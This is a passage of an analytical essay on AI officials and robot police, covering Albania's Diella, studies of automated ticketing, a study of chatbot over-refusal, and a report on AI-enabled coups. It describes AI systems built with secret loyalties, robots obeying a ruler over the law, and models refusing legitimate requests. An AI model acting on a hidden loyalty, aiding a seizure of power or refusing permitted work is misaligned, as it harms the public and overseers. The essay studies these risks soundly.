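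Under these principles, if Diella ranks bids in 2027, a losing company can hold the contracting official to account without having to sue a program. How firmly the principles would bind a future government is less certain, because the court stated them in a case it rejected without reaching the merits. One judge who agreed with the result thought the decrees' individual character was enough to reject the request, and criticised the majority for addressing questions the lawmakers had not raised.

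Two dissenting judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have decided the merits and struck the phrase down. They argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image. They had a point, because a government that tells citizens a program is their minister may lead them to direct complaints at an avatar when a person is responsible. The majority identified the right person for citizens to sue but let the misleading title stand.

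### Whether good results are enough

Many people would object to an AI governor even if it reduced crime, shortened hospital queues and balanced the budget better than any elected government had. The arguments from public authority and role reversal apply here, as does the more familiar objection that people have a claim to govern themselves even when someone else would do it better.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts on the grounds that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but this does not entitle the doctor to lock the patient's fridge. People can also reasonably disagree about who the experts are, so a claim to expertise cannot settle who should be in charge. Both problems remain if the expert is an AI system.

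Defenders of letting AI systems hold office can point out that democracies already give large powers to unelected officials, such as central bankers who set interest rates and judges who overturn laws. But legislatures usually write the central bank's mandate and can amend it, and someone accountable appoints the judges. An AI system that assesses bids under a published law could fit this pattern, but an AI governor could not because it would write its own mandate.

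A population could also vote to be governed by AI, and forbidding that choice would be an odd way to defend self-government. But citizens would need to be able to reverse the decision. If they could dismiss the system every four years, they would still be governing themselves, much as they do under an elected president. After twenty years, however, they might still have the legal power to dismiss it but be unable to do so in practice, because few people would remember how to run a ministry and pensions could go unpaid for months.

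The objection is weakest where people do not govern themselves now. Someone living under a brutal dictator has no vote to lose and might gain a great deal from an impartial machine, but in practice the dictator would choose the machine.

### Algocracy and the right to object

"Algocracy" means rule by algorithm. The philosopher John Danaher (2016) argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that it endangers the legitimacy of public decisions even if the algorithms decide well. He models the argument on Estlund's, but is most concerned that citizens will be unable to follow the reasoning behind decisions that affect them, and so cannot take much part in those decisions or object to them effectively.

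If the law awards a road contract to the cheapest qualified bidder, a losing builder can compare the prices and appeal if the result is wrong. If a model instead scores each bidder's expected reliability from several thousand items of data, the builder can learn that its own score was 61 and the winner's was 68, but not what to dispute. A language model could supply a fluent explanation, but the explanation might not describe what produced the score.

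Danaher considers two responses and doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing something else of value. People could keep such systems out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits. Or they could accommodate the systems, for instance by requiring human review or using technology to help citizens understand the results, but Danaher doubts that human understanding could keep up as the systems became more complex. The growth in AI capabilities since 2016 makes this worry more serious, because reviewers may now face systems that know more about the subject than they do.

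Human ministers are opaque too. A minister who gives a contract to a friend will cite price and quality, and no court can see the real motive. Courts therefore ask whether the stated reasons legally justify the decision. They could treat software the same way and cancel any award that the published reasons don't justify, regardless of what produced it. A government could also use only scoring formulas simple enough for bidders to recalculate their scores, and accept some loss of accuracy.

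This reply is good where a statute supplies the standard, as in procurement, but much weaker for a system with general authority. No court could say whether an AI governor's reasons for preferring hospitals to roads were legally sufficient, because that choice is political and people usually contest it by voting.

### Ruling through the machine

The people who build and maintain an AI system and supply its data can be bribed, even though the software cannot. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of Albania's parliament, told El País that AI in a system without integrity could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse. Tirana Times reported that Rama once joked about Diella, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father." A public official's first loyalty should be to the law, and a minister that the prime minister can reprogram is less independent than a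 human minister, who can at least resign in protest.

An official could rig a tender without hiding a secret loyalty in the software, by writing the specification so that only one company qualifies, giving the software false records of a rival's past work, or keeping the most valuable contracts outside the system. Threats could also work. Prosecutors in the AKSHI investigation suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders, according to IntelliNews. An honest AI evaluator would not have prevented this, because it would have scored the remaining bids correctly and awarded the contract to the bidder who had scared off the others.

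Supporters can reply that these weaknesses also affect human officials, who rely on the same specifications and databases, and that software that removes even one opportunity for corruption out of five is still progress. Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in Balkan law at King's College London, thinks people should judge Diella by its intended purpose of detecting irregularities among bidders and checking whether they qualify. Hoxhaj told El País in early 2026 that it was too soon for a proper assessment. That is fair, but the promise of tenders entirely free from corruption also came before a proper assessment was possible.

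A government could reduce the power of the people who build an AI official by publishing the code, having an outside body control changes to it and letting auditors rerun old tenders. These safeguards all depend on people independent of the government. In Albania, human prosecutors uncovered the alleged scheme at AKSHI, the state agency that developed the AI minister Diella, and Diella played no reported part. An AI official is therefore safest in a country whose courts and prosecutors already work well, but such a country also has the least need for an incorruptible minister.

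### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly over whether people should ever hand power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Axios reported on 25 November that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to such systems. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* gives a narrower summary of the report, in which people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humans will, and should, hand over authority safely and not fight to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the portrayal, saying that chief executive Dario Amodei had consistently supported human control and that the company trains Claude to preserve it.

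In a post the same day, which NDTV Profit reproduced, Amodei denied holding the view. Amodei compared government by AI with autocracy, whose defenders have claimed for thousands of years that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, Amodei wrote, societies should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. Amodei, who heads a company that might one day build an AI governor, is essentially making Estlund's argument.

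Amodei then distinguished governing from specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Amodei thought automating such tasks could save many lives, but that people might want limits where AI builds its own successors, destroys jobs too quickly or takes over work that people would rather do themselves. Amodei did not think any single body should decide all these cases.

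Critics pointed to earlier remarks that the post did not address. Amodei told The New York Times in February that he favoured handing control to AI where lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Neither remark proves that the denial was insincere. The first could refer to tasks such as an operation or an emergency landing, and the second was a prediction, not a recommendation.

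However, the line between tasks and governing is unclear in the cases that matter most for police robots and AI officials. Awarding a contract, refusing a benefit and stopping a driver are all specific tasks, but each is also an exercise of public power. Amodei's examples come mainly from private business, where a customer who dislikes an automated service can often go elsewhere, while a driver stopped by the police cannot choose a different force. If legitimacy is the reason humans should govern, it is also a reason for humans to make many of a government's smaller decisions.

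Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written earlier in the month that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement should ultimately limit AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he later rejected a gradual handover as well, and that preventing one would mean dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and deliberate transfers of control.

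Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. The two statements are consistent, since someone can oppose an outcome and still expect it.

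In public, then, all three executives oppose government by AI. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products much like Anthropic's. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, goes further, arguing that no company has a workable plan for keeping control once superintelligence exists. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building such systems. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, is more hopeful that people could stay in charge by using AI to monitor other AI. Mowshowitz notes that even this plan would need a limit on the speed of progress, which nobody knows how to set.

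A handover to AI might also happen without anyone deciding on it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, observes that organisations tend to give AI more and more of their work because those that do so succeed. A procurement office could do the same, first asking an AI to rank the bids, then reading only the top three, and finally signing whichever bid the AI ranks first. The Albanian court's principles would make the official who signs responsible throughout, but by the last stage that official would no longer be making the decision.

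## Whether machines can judge when to enforce the law

A speed camera can measure how fast a car is going, but the measurement doesn't settle whether the driver should pay a fine. Someone has to decide whether the rule covers what happened and, if it does, whether to act on it. Police officers routinely make both decisions. If machines took over enforcement, they would have to make these decisions themselves, or their programmers would have to make them in advance.

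### Why detection is not enough

Some rules are too vague to apply by measurement alone. A driver doing 80 miles per hour on an empty motorway at dawn may be less reckless than one doing 30 past a school gate, so no single speed limit can replace a law against reckless driving.

Other rules are precise but have exceptions that nobody wrote down. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) uses an example from the ethicist Patrick Lin. A branch sticks out into the road, and a human driver crosses the double yellow line to get round it. A driverless car that followed the traffic code exactly might stop suddenly instead, and the car behind could hit it. American law allows some exceptions through the defence of necessity, which protects people who broke a law to prevent a greater harm. But a court hears that defence only after someone has decided to bring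 a charge.

Officers also ignore clear breaches of the law. Most let drivers go 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit before they consider a ticket, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, distinguished "law on the books" from "law on the street" when he spoke to the site.

Plato argued in the *Statesman* that no law could prescribe what is best for everybody, because people and their actions differ too much. In practice, officials have to use their own judgement when a law does not suit the case.

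### When most alerts are false

Even detection calls for judgement when the offence or the suspect is rare. Suppose a patrol robot scans 100,000 faces a day, and 10 of them belong to people the police want to arrest. Its software detects 99 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Each day it will flag about 10 wanted people (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and about 100 others (0.001 × 99,990 = 99.99). About 100 of the 110 alerts are therefore false, and each alert has about a 9 per cent chance of being right (9.9 ÷ 109.89).

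This happens because the software is 990 times more likely to flag a wanted person than anyone else, but people who aren't wanted outnumber those who are by almost 10,000 to one. If software with the same error rates checked 100,000 riders, 5,000 of them without helmets, it would correctly flag 4,950 riders and wrongly flag 95, so 98 per cent of its alerts would be right. We can therefore learn little from a robot's good record with helmets about how it would do with fugitives.

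A robot that detained everyone it flagged as wanted would make about 36,500 wrongful detentions a year. An officer could quickly clear many of these people by comparing the two photographs, if officers kept checking carefully after so many false alarms. Engineers could also make the software require a closer match, but it would then miss more of the wanted people. A test of the software's accuracy cannot determine how many innocent people a city should stop to catch one who is wanted. That number should depend on whether the police want the person for murder or for an unpaid fine.

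### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Speed limits look much easier to automate than the confused street encounters behind the capacity argument. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested whether they are. They asked 52 third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, to write software that compared a car's speed with the limit and issued mock tickets. The students worked separately and had two weeks.

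The driving data came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute. The researchers manually built a second dataset of realistic speed limits.

The researchers gave three groups different instructions. One group had to implement the letter of the law, and another its intent, which Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains as tolerating minor infractions. The third group received a spoken briefing and a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

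Programs written to issue speeding tickets gave anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit for the same drive, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could receive more than 500 tickets in an hour. Police stationed at most two cars on that route on any day, and often none.

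The spread arose because the programmers had to answer questions that a speed limit leaves open. They had to decide, for example, whether a driver who stays above the limit for a minute commits one offence or sixty if the sensor takes a reading every second, and whether a long stretch of speeding is more serious than a short one. The car also went over the limit on hills when the driver had set the cruise control exactly at it, so each programmer had to choose whether to punish a driver who was trying to obey.

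The students had no legal training, and one commute in one car is a small sample of driving. A police force would probably write a full specification and test the software on many journeys, as the researchers recommend. That should make the programs agree more often, but the people who wrote the specification would then decide how strictly the speed limit was enforced.

### Who sets policy when law becomes software

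A legislature can publish a speed limit without saying how much speeding to tolerate or how to account for hills. Officers and their chiefs decide these matters, and residents can complain to them. Once a program issues the tickets, a contractor's programmer may make those decisions in code that no elected official has read. The researchers therefore warned against letting third parties code the law, Robohub reports, and suggested creating a standards body and letting outsiders inspect the code.

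They also asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. She may have been joking, but outsiders would need to see the code to find such an exemption.

Adding a lawyer to a programming team may not be enough to make its software apply the law correctly. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that would tell ordinary people how the law applied to them. Six teams paired a computer scientist with a senior law student, and the other nine had only computer scientists. Even the teams with a law student mostly produced software that gave wrong advice and made the law look harsher than it is. The participants didn't notice the errors. Experienced lawyers might have caught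 more of them, but errors that overstate the law are worrying because a police machine that made them would punish people who had not broken it.

Numerical rules can also be ambiguous. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) ran every admissible algorithmic reading of Italy's electoral law on data from the 2022 general election and found that the choice of reading could change the outcome. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) describes numerical traffic rules in Europe that have wild mathematical consequences when applied literally. It adds that legislators could miss some of these problems even if they wrote the law in something close to computer code.

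Major League Baseball had more time to automate a rule, and a simpler rule to automate, than most police forces will have. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) found that the league still needed seven years to settle on a system for calling strikes. The rulebook defines the strike zone, the area over home plate that a pitch must cross to count as a strike when the batter doesn't swing, and cameras can track the ball. But umpires had always used their own judgement in applying that definition, so the league had to decide which strike zone people wanted. The zone the system enforced in 2025 was different from the one in the rulebook.

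The league also decided against full automation. Umpires still call every pitch, and a team that disagrees can have the machine check the call, until the team has lost two challenges in a game. In a 2024 league survey, 54 per cent of players and coaches preferred this arrangement, 38 per cent wanted only human umpires and 8 per cent wanted the machine to make every call. Support for full automation was higher among fans, at 23 per cent, but more of them wanted only human umpires.

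Wang and colleagues conclude that it is better to think of an enforcement system as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. This is plainly right for a driver whose fine depends on the software's settings. It also means that a police force should consult the public about those settings, as the league consulted players and fans.

### The value of friction

Hartzog and colleagues argue that societies should preserve some of the human effort that automation removes from policing. Legislators wrote most laws on the assumption that enforcing them would take an officer's time. Because enforcement takes time, police have to choose their cases, and someone has a chance to notice when a punishment would be absurd. Software can issue each extra ticket with almost no human effort, and so can make perfect enforcement feasible for laws that legislators never expected to be enforced that way.

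They divide the process into surveillance, analysis and action. If a city automates one, it should deliberately keep or add human effort in the others. For example, a city with traffic cameras could have an officer approve each ticket, and a city that also automated the tickets could give drivers a hearing with a person. Iowa City went further and drafted an ordinance that required an officer to be at the scene, see the violation and personally issue the ticket. This keeps a lot of human effort in the process but removes most of the reason to buy a camera.

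They also argue that a free society needs people to be able to break the law, citing Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Henry David Thoreau, who all broke laws for moral reasons. This is a better argument against machines that make offences impossible than against machines that punish them. The public saw King go to jail, but a system that kept him from marching would have silenced the protest. At the 2013 conference, Hartzog similarly called perfect prevention more troubling than perfect enforcement.

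For speeding, the case for friction is weaker than it seems from the figure of 500 tickets, because drivers who expect a ticket slow down. *Data Enforced* (2021) looked at 29 speed cameras in Washington, D.C. In their first month, the cameras cited an average of 1.18 per cent of passing traffic. Twelve months later the figure was 0.79 per cent, a fall of about a third. Some drivers may have learned to brake only near the cameras, but a driver who received 500 tickets in one day would be unlikely to drive the same way the next.

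Friction in enforcement also protects people who don't deserve protection, such as a driver who speeds through a village every night and has never met a patrol. If a speed limit is tolerable only because police rarely enforce it, legislatures should raise the limit or cut the fine. But legislatures are slow and cannot foresee every situation, so some friction is still worth having for the cases that even a better law would miss. It is most valuable where the penalty is severe or the rule is vague.

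### Discretion is where bias enters

The main reply to Hartzog and colleagues is that officers do not hand out leniency evenly. *Man vs. Machine*, a study of speeding tickets in Lafayette, Louisiana, used tickets from automated cameras to estimate who was speeding. Ticketed drivers were significantly more likely to be Black or female when an officer had issued the ticket than when a camera had. This comparison doesn't reveal the officers' motives, but a driver who pays a fine that others escape is worse off whatever the motive.

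Officers can also show leniency by writing a lower speed on a ticket than the one they measured, and Boston officers had a reputation for doing so. *Detecting Racial Bias in Speed Discounting* (2010) found that minority officers were harsher than white officers to all drivers, especially minority drivers. The size of a fine therefore depended partly on which officer stopped the car, though the result doesn't fit a simple account of white officers favouring white drivers.

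Hartzog and colleagues concede that police discretion has problems. They cite Joh's argument that automation could transform policing, because officers often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes. If cameras replaced those stops, officers would lose that pretext. Supporters of speed cameras make the same point in *Speeding into the Future*.

Cameras have not ended the racial dispute, however. Gipson Rankin, Moses and Powers argue in *Automated Stategraft* (2024) that American cities use automated traffic enforcement to fill budget gaps, and that Black communities increasingly bear the brunt of it. Philadelphia earned $17 million from red-light camera fines in 2013, according to Hartzog and colleagues. A city that depends on this income has a reason to set its machines strictly and be slow to correct them.

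A city could keep some leniency without leaving it to individual officers. It could publish a tolerance of, say, five miles per hour, have the machine apply it to everyone, and let a person hear any driver who claims an emergency. The routine favours would then go to all drivers equally. Appeals can bring inequality back, though, since people with time, money and fluent English are more likely to make them. Harry Surden, a law professor who moderated the 2013 session, pointed to YouTube's automatic copyright takedowns, which sometimes remove legitimate videos, and said that appealing should be as easy as the takedown. For traffic fines, that might mean replying to a text message instead of going to court.

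### Whether language models change the result

The programs of 2013 could respond only to situations their programmers had anticipated. A language model might respond to a plea that nobody foresaw, which partly answers the objection that programmers must decide everything in advance. But the model could still misjudge how much leniency the public wants, or whether a driver is lying.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether chatbots would help people get round rules that do not deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. A language model wrote 1,290 requests for help, involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. In some requests, the rule was sound and a good model should refuse. In the others, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly,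 or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Automated checks rejected cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, which newer models have since overtaken. A second language model classified the answers, and two human reviewers closely agreed with it on which ones helped. Of 19,430 answers about defective rules, 75.4 per cent were refusals, including answers that offered sympathy or general information but no way to do what the user had asked. The models did distinguish somewhat between defective and sound rules, since they helped with only 4.2 per cent of requests to evade sound ones.

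Many of the requests required knowledge that could itself be dangerous, such as how to get round a security system. When the researchers excluded these, the models still refused 59.6 per cent of the time. In 57.5 per cent of the answers about defective rules, the model considered whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, but often still refused to help.

The cases most relevant to a machine enforcer are those in which the rule was sound but the user had a strong reason to break it, because a police officer faces the same situation when stopping a parent who is speeding to hospital. The models helped in 22.7 per cent of these cases, a lower rate than for any other kind of defect. A police robot with the same disposition might understand the parent's explanation and still issue the ticket.

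The models also differed from one another almost as widely as the programmers had. The most restrictive helped with 7.7 per cent of requests about defective rules, and the most permissive, Grok-4, with 58 per cent. But Grok-4 also helped people evade 33.5 per cent of the sound rules, so it was not a better judge of rules. A city that switched its enforcement from one company's model to another's could therefore change how strictly it applied the law without anyone voting on it. Detailed instructions from the police might narrow the difference, but the study did not test this because it gave the models only the user's request.

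Refusing to help someone break a rule also differs from punishing them for it. An officer who would never tell a driver how to dodge a speed camera may still let that driver off with a warning. None of the models had the role of an officer or the power to impose penalties, so their refusals cannot show how they would use that power. Some refusals may have been sensible. The model that classified the answers marked about 70 per cent of those that didn't help as mentioning a harm separate from the broken rule, such as physical danger. Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high, and their human reviewers often disagreed with the model's classifications, so the share of blind refusals is uncertain.

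In a closer test, researchers would have a model decide whether to fine, warn or release the drivers in recorded traffic stops, then change a driver's name or accent to see whether the decision changed.

Such a test would not settle how much independence a city should want. When an officer lets a speeding parent go, the speed limit still applies to everyone else. A robot that stopped enforcing a law because it judged the law unjust would be making a decision that belongs to legislators and courts in a democracy. That is a good reason to want machines that usually follow rules they might disagree with. But one of the requests in *Blind Refusal* came from a journalist trying to evade an authoritarian government's censors, and in that case a machine that followed the rules would be helping the censors.

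## Whether machine police would act against the public

A machine that follows rules whether or not they are just is most dangerous when its commanders are breaking the law. Rulers who want to use force against the public have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry it out, any of whom may refuse. A ruler with a robot police force might need far fewer such people.

### The check that human forces provide

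At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. He sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which could vote to end it. A Seoul court later found that Yoon had told the head of the army's special forces to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, meaning the lawmakers, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon’s martial law claim* (2026). Enough lawmakers still got in to vote against martial law at 01:02, and the cabinet lifted it within hours.

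They had time partly because officers refused orders or stalled. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes several of them. Military helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace, and he turned them away three times because nobody would say clearly why they were flying, which delayed them by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, ordered to bring out the lawmakers, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, did not carry out Yoon's telephoned order to help arrest politicians and others on a list. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers on their way to search the election commission killed time by eating instant noodles at a convenience store.

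When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because of citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*. Without them, the Assembly's legal power might not have been enough. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that an earlier president ignored a similar vote in 1952.

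Few of those involved refused every order, but half-hearted obedience can be enough to defeat a plan that depends on speed. The Constitutional Court also found that the police commissioner had ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly, so some lawmakers had to climb fences and others never got in. The soldiers at the election commission took staff members' phones and photographed the computer system. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces chief, sent troops to the Assembly but said three days later that he had defied an order to drag the lawmakers out, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a court sentenced Kwak in September 2026 to nine years in prison for his part in the insurrection.

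South Korea seems to fit a wider pattern. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that campaigns were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. Some of those soldiers and police probably defected because the campaign already seemed to be winning, so the comparison may overstate how much defections helped.

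Human refusal is also an unreliable check. Won observes that the worst atrocities often happen because subordinates carry out their leaders' orders. An army that can refuse a president can also overthrow one, and human soldiers have carried out every military coup. A machine force that truly put the law first would be less likely to commit atrocities or stage a coup.

### How machines could remove it

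Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. The report describes three developments that could let a small group, or even one person, seize power with little human help.

Singular loyalty means that a machine workforce obeys one leader instead of the law or an institution. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. As a result, the robots obey some illegal orders. A city could make the same mistake with police robots if its contract required them to obey both the law and the police chief but didn't specify what to do when the two conflict.

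A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve someone other than the person or body it is supposed to act for. A robot with a secret loyalty might pass every safety test and patrol normally for years, until the person it really served gave it an order. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely person to arrange this. Such an executive could tell the company's AI systems to build the loyalty into the systems they design, which would pass it on in turn. In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very hard to do this to a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, but expected it to become easier as AI took over the work of human developers, although detection methods would improve too.

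The third danger is exclusive access, where a few people control AI systems far more capable than anyone else's. Their AI might be able to hack other people's police robots, so they might not need any of their own. They could also use it to design weapons or plan a conventional coup. Exclusive access makes secret loyalties more dangerous too, because outside auditors with weaker AI might be unable to find them.

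Forethought stresses that all three dangers depend on AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, and that the first two also require governments to deploy it widely. Hangzhou's traffic robots cannot make a cyclist stop, so they could not hold a parliament building. But a ruler would not have to automate a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened, and police in Seoul obstructed lawmakers mainly by controlling the entrances, which is much simpler than fighting.

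The number of people who could refuse an order to act against the public depends on how much autonomy the robots have. If officers steered 1,000 robots remotely, one each, a ruler would need 1,000 cooperative operators. If each officer supervised 50 robots that acted on their own, the ruler would need only 20 loyal officers and could probably find them. With fully autonomous robots, one person might be enough. Using fewer officers per robot saves money, which makes large robot patrols attractive to police departments, but it also leaves fewer people who could refuse. Technicians who charge and repair the robots could refuse to work, but this would not stop robots that were already charged.

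### A thousand officers and a thousand robots

Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 officers to clear a parliament building, and each officer independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. On average 200 will refuse, and the number will almost always be between 160 and 240. The chance that all of them obey is 0.8 to the power of 1,000, which is effectively zero. If the ruler instead sends 1,000 robots that all run one model, and the model has the same 20 per cent chance of refusing, every robot will make the same choice. There is then an 80 per cent chance that all 1,000 obey and a 20 per cent chance that none do.

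An average of 200 refuse in both cases, so the robots are no more obedient overall. Whether they suit the ruler better depends on how many must obey for the plan to work. If 900 must obey, the plan will almost certainly fail with officers but will succeed four times in five with robots. If only 700 must obey, it will almost certainly succeed with officers, because about 800 will obey, but will fail one time in five with robots.

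However, a ruler with access to the robots' model could improve those odds by testing the order on a private copy and rewording it if the copy refused. If each wording independently had an 80 per cent chance of working, at least one of two would work 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2²). Forethought expects that leaders could also use AI to write justifications that win over military systems. It would be much harder to rehearse an illegal order with 1,000 human officers without any of them warning the public.

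The assumption that officers decide independently is also too simple, because they follow their commanders and watch what their colleagues do. Colonel Cho's decision kept a whole body of troops away from the Assembly. If the 1,000 officers belonged to ten units that each followed its commander, and each commander had a 0.2 chance of refusing, the chance that everyone obeyed would be about 11 per cent (0.8 to the power of 10). This is far more than zero but still far less than 80 per cent.

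The same correlation would protect the public if the model reliably refused illegal orders. Won writes that the South Korean army's 1st Corps did not send troops after its legal director, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, said the order was illegal, while other corps did. If every corps had consisted of robots running a model that judged as Ryu did, none would have deployed. This is a powerful argument for machine police, but only if the model judges correctly. A model that wrongly judged a flood evacuation order illegal would leave the whole city without police robots when people needed them.

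### Machines that put the law before their owners

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals want them, at least in government and other high-stakes settings. Such an agent would be loyal within the law, unlike an "AI henchman", which would follow the law only to keep its principal out of trouble. Human officials also hesitate to break the law because they can be imprisoned or sued themselves, penalties that don't deter a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar an AI agent from certain government jobs unless it had been shown to follow the law rigorously.

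They do not expect programmers to translate statutes into code, as the students at West Point tried to do with a speed limit. Language models can already read statutes and court decisions and reason about them with some reliability, and a future system could consult a lawyer in a hard case.

An alternative is to give the machines good values and let them refuse immoral orders. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate guide because it comes from a public political process, whereas an AI company's staff would probably choose the values. If a city's police robots refused orders on the basis of their manufacturer's ethics, the manufacturer would have a veto over policing.

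A law-following robot would still need to know which laws to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues think it matters far more that an AI agent obeys the constitution and the law against murder than that it never jaywalks, and that a duty to obey every law might be too burdensome. They also doubt that the agent should always refuse an action that might be unlawful, because it is often hard to predict how a law applies and legal systems may need some disobedience to develop. For a police robot, the rules on force, arrest, searches and elections could reasonably be absolute, with some flexibility on the rest. The robot could then drive across a solid road line to reach an injured person but could not break into a house without legal authority.

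### How a robot would know that an order was illegal

Someone also has to decide how the robot works out what the law requires. It could use its own legal judgement, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that this might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions and destabilise the legal order. They find it more appealing to have the robot predict what a court would decide. Its predictions would have to ignore illegitimate ways to win, such as hiding evidence or bribing the judge, and this method would be little help with the many rules that bind a government but rarely come before a court.

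The choice of method could have mattered in South Korea. A president there can lawfully declare martial law in an emergency, and no court had ruled on Yoon's declaration when soldiers were deciding what to do. The law required military personnel to obey official orders from their superiors, and still did in June 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders*. A robot that checked only whether its orders came from the right person would have obeyed, while one that predicted the Constitutional Court's decision might have refused. The constitution allows martial law only in a war or a comparable emergency, and South Korea was not in one. The court later voted unanimously to remove Yoon from office.

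The defence ministry has since considered letting soldiers object to an order, have its legality assessed, and then refuse it in certain cases. Opposition lawmakers worry that soldiers could abuse this right and disrupt the chain of command. A robot could object within a second, but this would help only if the person who answered did not owe their job to the ruler. The robot would also need a default for when nobody answered. It could refuse to use irreversible force but continue harmless work. During disputed martial law, for example, it would direct traffic but not drag anyone out of parliament.

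Courts can disagree even after months of argument. According to WFTV's *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, South Korea's Supreme Court voted 9 to 3 in 2026 to overturn the conviction of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's former prime minister, for helping to impose martial law. It sent the case back to the court that had sentenced him to 15 years. The dispute was about Han's intent, not whether martial law was legal, but it shows how hard it can be to predict a court's ruling.

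If robots followed the latest ruling, one judge could change how every police robot in the country behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that this would magnify individual judges' mistakes and unusual views, and increase the pressure on judges. They suggest that panels of judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear such disputes first. They leave open the harder problem of whether a robot could refuse a president's interpretation of the law, since American presidents have the authority to interpret it for the executive branch. If the president's interpretation always prevailed, the safeguard would be weakest against the president, whom it most needs to restrain.

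### When the law itself is unjust

On 1 December 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks, a Black woman who had refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. A robot that applied the local segregation laws would have arrested her too. A robot that predicted the Supreme Court's view might have left her alone, because the Court had already ruled against segregated schools, and within a year it upheld a ruling against segregated buses. But such prediction helps only where a higher law overrides the unjust one. In South Africa under apartheid, parliament had validly passed the laws that controlled where Black people could live and travel, so a law-following robot would have enforced them.

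O'Keefe and colleagues accept that law-following systems would not be morally perfect, since the law permits many immoral acts and sometimes requires them. Their proposal could therefore stop a ruler who breaks the law, but not one who controls the legislature and changes the law first. Such a ruler might prefer law-following robots to human officers, some of whom would ignore violations.

Designers could give robots a short list of acts they must refuse whatever the law says, such as firing on peaceful crowds. Someone would still have to decide what goes on the list, but people who disagree about most moral questions could probably agree on a few prohibitions.

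### The critics' case

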